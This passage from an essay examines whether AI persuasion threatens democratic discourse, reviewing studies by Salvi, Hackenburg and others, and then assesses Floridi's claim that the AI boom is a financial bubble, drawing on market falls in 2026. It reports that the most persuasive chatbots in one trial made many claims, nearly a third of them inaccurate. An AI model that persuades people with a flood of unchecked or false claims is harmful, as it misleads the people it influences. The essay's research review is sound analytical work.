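McKenna is still worried, but about how many arguments AI can produce and who controls them. Like the sophists of ancient Greece, who taught argument for money, a language model will argue for whichever side a user requests. People who want to think well about a disputed question need arguments from several sides, and they rely on other people, the press and universities to supply them. McKenna calls this the "marketplace of arguments". No one person can flood the market, because writing arguments takes time, but an AI company can produce enormous numbers of them within minutes. Very few companies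 can afford to build leading models, and those few could crowd out everyone else even if they meant well and all their arguments were good. McKenna doubts that ethical rules would solve this, because people who disagree about a vaccine will also disagree about whether an AI campaign for it is honest.

The two philosophers are closer than McKenna suggests. Floridi also stresses scale. Much of what he calls hypersuasion is manipulation or selection of content, whereas McKenna mainly discusses systems that give people reasons. They disagree about whether AI can influence a person more than another human could, and Floridi puts much more weight on what the system knows about that person.

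### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

Early studies supported Floridi's view. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT could write effective messages tailored to a reader's personality, politics or moral values. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found that political advertisements tailored to personality worked better than untailored ones.

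In the best-known experiment, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 participants debated live for about ten minutes with either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who lacked it. Without it, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a person.

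Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data isolates the effect of the data. Salvi and colleagues first reported that difference as statistically significant, but their *Author Correction* (2026) fixed a calculation error and withdrew the claim. The estimated advantage is now 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The experiment was too small to show whether the data made no difference or more than doubled the odds.

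Larger trials point to a small effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers could then compare several ways of making a model more persuasive:

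| Change to the AI system | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving it or training it on personal information | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train it | 1.59 |
| Telling it to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size but with different later training | 3.50 |

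No method of personalisation added more than one point. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion much better, explaining 44% of the variation between experimental conditions. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

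So Floridi seems to be wrong about what makes today's chatbots persuasive. He could reply that the models in these trials had limited personal information. Hackenburg and colleagues gave them a person's opinion, their explanation of it and, in some conditions, nine demographic and political facts, far less than a company can learn from years of searches and messages. He could also point out that conversation is personal. In the same trials, talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, perhaps partly because the model could answer the objection a person had just raised. That is a reasonable defence of the idea that adapting to people matters, but a model can adapt in this way without having a profile of the person.

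### Is AI only as persuasive as people?

The same results also weaken McKenna's case. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI system with every setting chosen for maximum persuasion would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. They did not compare it with human persuaders, but they think AI could surpass even the best human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly.

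Chatbots also shifted voters' support for presidential candidates, a subject on which one would expect voters to be on their guard. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 US election. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The shift occurred even though participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). It is small for any one voter, and most of them presumably would not have voted differently.

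Vigilance may be less useful against a large number of factual claims than against an obvious sales pitch. A sensible person should respond to evidence, but the most persuasive systems in the British trials made roughly 22 claims per conversation, and nobody can check that many in nine minutes. Of those claims, 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all conditions. The falsehoods were probably a side effect, because telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. This fits the double-charge thesis well, since developers could optimise a system for persuasion without wanting to deceive anyone and still make it less truthful.

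McKenna's claim about control also needs revising. When Hackenburg and colleagues added the reply-picking model to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that can run on a laptop, its persuasive effect rose from about six points to nine, matching or exceeding that of a much larger version of GPT-4o. A few companies may still control which arguments people see, since they own the platforms and the popular assistants, but others can produce persuasive arguments too.

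### From opinions to actions

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) point out in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that most trials measure only what people say they think shortly after a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, and PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reported that about a third remained weeks later in the study by Lin and colleagues. But a small change in opinion can last a month without changing what a person does.

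Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured behaviour directly. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website. People the AI had tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second, than people who had talked to an AI about something neutral. In the first experiment, they also gave an average of eight pence more from a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition.

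Different versions of the AI were best at changing opinions and at getting signatures. Arguing from facts was among the best ways to change people's views and the worst of eight strategies for getting them to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but it gained the extra signatures mostly by mobilising people who already did.

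This is more compatible with Floridi's view than the opinion trials are. If AI is best at getting sympathetic people to act, a campaign gains a lot from knowing who they are, and personal data can help it find them even if everyone gets the same message. None of the experiments tested this directly. Tailoring the message itself has mixed effects on behaviour. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised donations in one study but not in another, and appeals tailored to a different kind of person than the recipient did worse than generic ones.

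The petition results do not show that AI can steer people's lives. The researchers paid participants, and signing a petition takes little effort. Outside a survey, most people would probably close the window when a chatbot started to lecture them about democratic reform. Hackenburg and colleagues also suspect that getting people to engage is the main obstacle. People already engage with recommender systems and everyday assistants, so these are more worrying, but the trials provide little evidence about them.

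### Preventing, minimising and withstanding hypersuasion

In his editorial, Floridi calls for a strategy to prevent, minimise and withstand the harm from hypersuasion. The strategy's four main parts are privacy, fair competition, accountability and education. He adds that these must be supported by ethical and legal frameworks that regulators enforce.

Protecting privacy is mainly preventive. If the builder of the bypass cannot get data about the resident and her child, the campaign has no profile to work from. On the evidence so far, protecting privacy would do little to stop a chatbot that persuades with a mass of facts. It would do more against recommender systems, and against campaigns that look for sympathetic people to mobilise.

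Competition and accountability should limit the damage from persuasion that happens anyway. With fair competition, opponents of the bypass can run their own campaign and no single persuader dominates, which also addresses McKenna's main worry. But this works only if the same people hear both sides, which a filter bubble prevents. Accountability means an identifiable person or company answers for what the system does. Regulators could start with accuracy, because it is measurable. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model to check more than 466,000 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers in a sample. Enforcement would be much harder against an anonymous group running an open model on its own computers.

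Education is meant to help people resist the persuasion that still reaches them, and there is some evidence that suspicion helps. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. But the researchers had told it to defend the consensus of academic economists and not to invent evidence, so suspicion made people less likely to accept a correction that was probably right. Floridi's remedy requires people to learn when to distrust AI, which would be harder to teach than general distrust.

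## The argument that AI hype is a tech bubble

In *Why the AI Hype is another Tech Bubble* (September 2024), Floridi compares the surge of AI hype and investment that followed ChatGPT with five earlier tech bubbles and concludes that it is a bubble too. He warns that its bursting may lead to an AI winter, a period when funding and interest shrink because AI has disappointed people.

### Five bubbles and what they share

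A tech bubble is a rise in the prices of technology companies far beyond what their earnings justify, followed by a sharp fall. People who doubt a company's prospects may still buy its shares if they expect to sell them to someone else for more, so prices can keep rising for years. Floridi uses five cases, which PPC Land's *Yale study AI market shows classic tech bubble signs* lists with their dates:

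- In the dot-com bubble (late 1990s to early 2000s), investors paid high prices for internet companies, many of which had never made a profit.
- In the telecom bubble (1996–2002), companies borrowed heavily to build networks for traffic that arrived years later than they expected.
- In the Chinese tech bubble (2014–2015), small investors, many of them using borrowed money, drove up share prices that then crashed.
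- In the cryptocurrency bubble (2011–2024), the prices of digital currencies such as Bitcoin soared and collapsed several times.
- In the tech stock bubble (2020–2021), shares in companies that people relied on during the pandemic rose steeply and then fell.

Floridi finds five features in all the tech bubbles he examines: a potentially disruptive technology, speculation that runs ahead of what the technology can do, new measures of value, many retail investors (individuals investing their own money), and inadequate regulation.

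Floridi argues that AI has all five features of a tech bubble. Companies were marketing it as a solution for every industry. OpenAI had reportedly spent $8.5 billion on training and staff by July 2024 and was heading for a loss of about $5 billion, but a month later investors valued it at over $100 billion. PPC Land reports that investors were paying less attention to profits than to the number of parameters in a model (the values it adjusts in training), its benchmark scores, and its stars on GitHub, where programmers share code and mark projects they like. Individual investors were joining in. The EU had only just approved its AI Act, and the United States relied mostly on state laws.

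Floridi accepts that AI is useful. DirectIndustry's *Is Generative AI Just Another Tech Bubble?* (2024) quotes his comparison of AI with electricity. The first power stations date from the 1880s, but factories became much more productive only in the 1910s and 1920s, a delay that he puts at 30 years. He expects AI to be quicker, but still to take "many years, not months". The delay matters because a company that borrows to meet demand can go bankrupt if that demand comes ten years late.

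To limit the damage when the bubble bursts, Floridi recommends that businesses build sustainable models around real uses and plan further ahead, that governments develop effective regulation, and that the public learn more about technology and finance. This advice would be sensible even if there were no bubble. It is little help to a pension fund deciding whether to sell its shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

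### The winter Floridi forecast in 2020

Floridi had already forecast an AI winter in *AI and Its New Winter* (Floridi, 2020), a February 2020 editorial. He recalled winters in the late 1970s and around 1990, called another one "predictable", and wrote that it was coming. He thought hype distracted people from real problems, but he also worried that the backlash would be excessive and that people would throw out useful tools along with their illusions, which would be a case of the underuse he warns about in his ethics. He wanted people to treat AI as "a normal technology, neither as a miracle nor as a plague".

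The AI winter that Floridi forecast did not come. OpenAI released GPT-3 within months and ChatGPT in November 2022, and investment then rose far above its 2020 level. The forecast was wrong on any ordinary reading, and Floridi, who ended the same editorial by contrasting philosophy with futurology, would have done better to leave it out. His advice about backlash is still good.

Floridi doesn't seem to regard it as a mistake. In the 2026 ISSNAF interview, he said he stood by a newspaper column from the same month, in which he rejected both the promise that AI would solve everything and the fear that it would end humanity. He added that "predictions that carry dates can be checked". That is a fair standard, but his own forecasts of an AI winter and a burst bubble have no dates.

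The two texts also explain AI winters differently. In 2020 Floridi described a winter as a time when business and the media cool down and investors become more discerning. In 2024 he wrote that AI's earlier ups and downs were technological and scientific, "not financial and economical", which makes the present boom look new. This overstates the difference, because money was part of earlier winters too, though the amounts at stake are now far larger. Governments cut research funding in the 1970s, and the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987.

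### What five burst bubbles can show

All five of Floridi's cases ended in a crash, so they cannot show how often a boom with the same features ends without one. If just one other boom had these features and did not burst, the crash rate would be five out of six. If there were 20 others, it would be five out of 25, or 20%.

Some booms do seem to be mistaken for bubbles. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* notes that many people were wrongly convinced of a tech bubble about a decade earlier. Peter Oppenheimer of Goldman Sachs, whom DirectIndustry contrasts with Floridi, sees the rise in AI shares as a continuation of technology companies' strong returns since the 2008 financial crisis. He also compares AI with canals and the telephone, as foundational technologies that attracted a lot of capital. Canals are an awkward example, since Britain's canal mania of the 1790s ended badly for many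 shareholders. Goldman Sachs did not rule out a crash.

The features are also vague. Floridi does not specify how many retail investors are too many or how far speculation has to outpace reality. Almost any important invention is disruptive and arrives before the laws that will govern it, so these two of the five features can hardly distinguish a bubble from a healthy boom. In 2020 Floridi had criticised commentators who insisted that regulation would always come too late for AI. He can consistently hold that regulation is often, though not always, weak, but then he needs a way to measure when it is too weak.

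The forecast has no date, which makes it hard to use and hard to refute, since the crash could always come later. In September 2024, the month of Floridi's article, *As the AI Bubble Deflates, the Ethics of Hype* (Duarte, 2024) described increasing signs that the bubble might be starting to burst. Instead, OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion that October to $500 billion a year later, according to The Conversation's *What could burst the AI bubble?*. An early warning can still turn out to be right. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, spoke of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, and the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology shares, nearly quadrupled before its peak in March 2000. By October 2002 it was lower than when Greenspan spoke.

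Weston (2025) replied to Floridi on a personal blog, arguing that healthcare is a counterexample because AI is already transforming the work. This doesn't address Floridi's argument. He agrees that AI can be transformative, and the internet transformed shopping after the dot-com crash had ruined many online retailers. A counterexample would have to show that AI companies earn enough to justify their valuations, or soon will.

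### The five features two years later

The first feature is now beyond dispute. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and AI systems have resolved famous open problems in mathematics.

Spending is still far ahead of revenue. Stratechery compared OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of infrastructure deals with its reported $13 billion of revenue in 2025. The deals are worth more than 100 times that revenue, although they run over several years. OpenAI's $500 billion valuation was nearly 40 times the same revenue. *When it all comes crashing down* (2025), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported that large technology companies were each spending $72 billion to $125 billion a year on chips and data centres. *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, cited a forecast that data centres would need about $700 billion of funding in 2026.

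Some of the revenue comes from the investors themselves. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on the chip maker's products, the chip maker reports $10 billion in sales before the public has paid for anything. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, which buys its chips, and owns 11% of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. Equipment makers in the telecom bubble similarly lent money to their customers, and lost much of it when those customers failed. Bucci (2026), in *Le aziende dell'AI si finanziano a vicenda*, warns that governments could end up carrying part of the risk through public purchases and incentives.

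The evidence on new measures of value is weaker. Benchmark scores still get press coverage, but investors also still care about profits. *L'AI verso una nuova bolla?* (Sky TG24, 2026) reported that by November 2026 lenders and investors were imposing stricter conditions on AI companies. Traditional measures can also reveal excess. *AI's double bubble trouble* (Thornhill, 2025) noted that the data company Palantir traded at 225 times its expected annual profit, the highest ratio in the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

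Retail investors are harder to assess. Gulf Times' *Are we in a financial bubble?* cites borrowed money and the growth of options that expire within a day, which suggest that more individuals are gambling on shares. But Maghyereh and Awartani (2025), in *The speculative tech bubbles of US artificial intelligence sector*, stress the large role of institutions such as investment funds. They cite Floridi on the fear of missing out, but think AI may have a firmer foundation than the dot-com companies did, partly because so much of the investment is in hardware.

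As for regulation, the prospect of more of it helped to bring prices down.

### The fall of late 2026

The first serious trouble came on 14 October 2026, when CoreWeave's shares fell more than 20%. Lubello (2026), in *I primi scricchiolii dell'intelligenza artificiale*, connected investors' fears with heavy debts, energy costs and disappointing revenue, but thought the episode might soon be forgotten. Three weeks later, the Democrats won the US midterm elections and investors began to expect closer scrutiny of AI and delays to data centres. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to nearly 12% below its 6 October record, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Nvidia lost 9% that day and AMD lost 17%. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, reported that the wider S&P 500 fell 4.4%.

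The Nasdaq Composite lost almost another 2% on 4 December. Investors were asking whether AI companies could earn enough to pay for their infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026). Nvidia fell 7.36% that day and AMD about 7%. Chip makers had also done worse than the wider market on 5 November. The Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks their shares, fell as much as 11.2% that day to its lowest level in more than six months, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

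The Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, more than six times its drop from the October 2026 record. The dot-com crash also started faster, with a loss of about a third in its first five weeks. The fall of late 2026 is a correction, the usual term for a drop of at least 10% from a peak, and it could be the start of a larger decline or a temporary interruption. Even after this drop, the index was about a third higher than when Floridi published his article.

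The November fall fits the fifth feature better than the others. If shares drop because voters want limits on data centres, investors had presumably assumed that nobody would impose any. But this also makes the fall poor evidence that AI does not work, because investors can lose money on a data centre that a county refuses to approve even if the model that would have run there is good.

### Overpriced shares, oversold technology and slower research

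The word "bubble" combines three claims: that AI shares are overpriced, that companies have oversold the technology, and that research will slow down. Any one of them could be true without the others.

The claim about prices has the most support. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund, the Bank of England and several large banks were all warning about valuations. Thornhill reported that people in Silicon Valley often reply by distinguishing a "good" industrial bubble, which leaves useful infrastructure behind, from a "bad" financial one. Thornhill thought both were probably under way. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, defended the investors by saying that they expect enormous long-term returns and "are not stupid", but many intelligent people also bought telecom shares in 1999. A better defence is that the largest buyers of chips have profitable businesses to pay for them,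 which most dot-com companies lacked. This defence applies much better to the big technology companies than to CoreWeave, or to OpenAI, which was on course to use up $8.5 billion of cash in 2025. Some AI companies were almost certainly overpriced, but that does not establish a bubble across the whole sector.

Floridi still holds the second claim. In New York in November 2026, he said that big technology companies had "sold too many promises", according to Italpress' *Intelligenza artificiale, Floridi a New York* (2026). Three scholars in LSE's *Should you believe the AI hype?* (2026) likewise argued that public talk about AI had outrun its technical abilities. Some of the promises were wild. But the economist Servaas Storm argued more specifically in late 2025 that more data and chips could not fundamentally improve language models beyond a certain point, because the models only match patterns.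 The mathematical results of 2026 count heavily against the idea that AI had reached that point.

If AI is agency without intelligence, as Floridi argues, customers are paying for successful action, and they lose nothing when a system proves a theorem or repairs a program without understanding it. That lack of understanding is therefore no reason to value AI companies less. To argue that AI is a bubble, Floridi needs evidence about costs and sales, which his 2024 figures for OpenAI began to supply.

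The claim that research will slow has the least support. There was no sign of an AI winter by December 2026, and the technology was advancing faster than when Floridi first predicted one. A crash need not cause one. People quoted in *AI winter and AI bubble* (Nerlich, 2025) pointed out that the dot-com crash did not make the internet obsolete. The telecom companies also left behind cables that others later used cheaply. AI chips would not stay useful for as long, because newer ones overtake them within a few years.

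Research could still suffer if the money for computing power ran out. The forecast cited by the Institute for New Economic Thinking suggests that the largest companies could probably cover their 2026 needs from cash and high-quality bonds, but that by 2030 data centres will need more than $1.4 trillion, which is more than current markets can provide. Companies that depend on loans would run short first. The Korea Times reported that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record in November 2026. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity that the United States expects to add in 2028. Losing that capacity would slow the growth of computing power, but slower growth would still be far from an AI winter.
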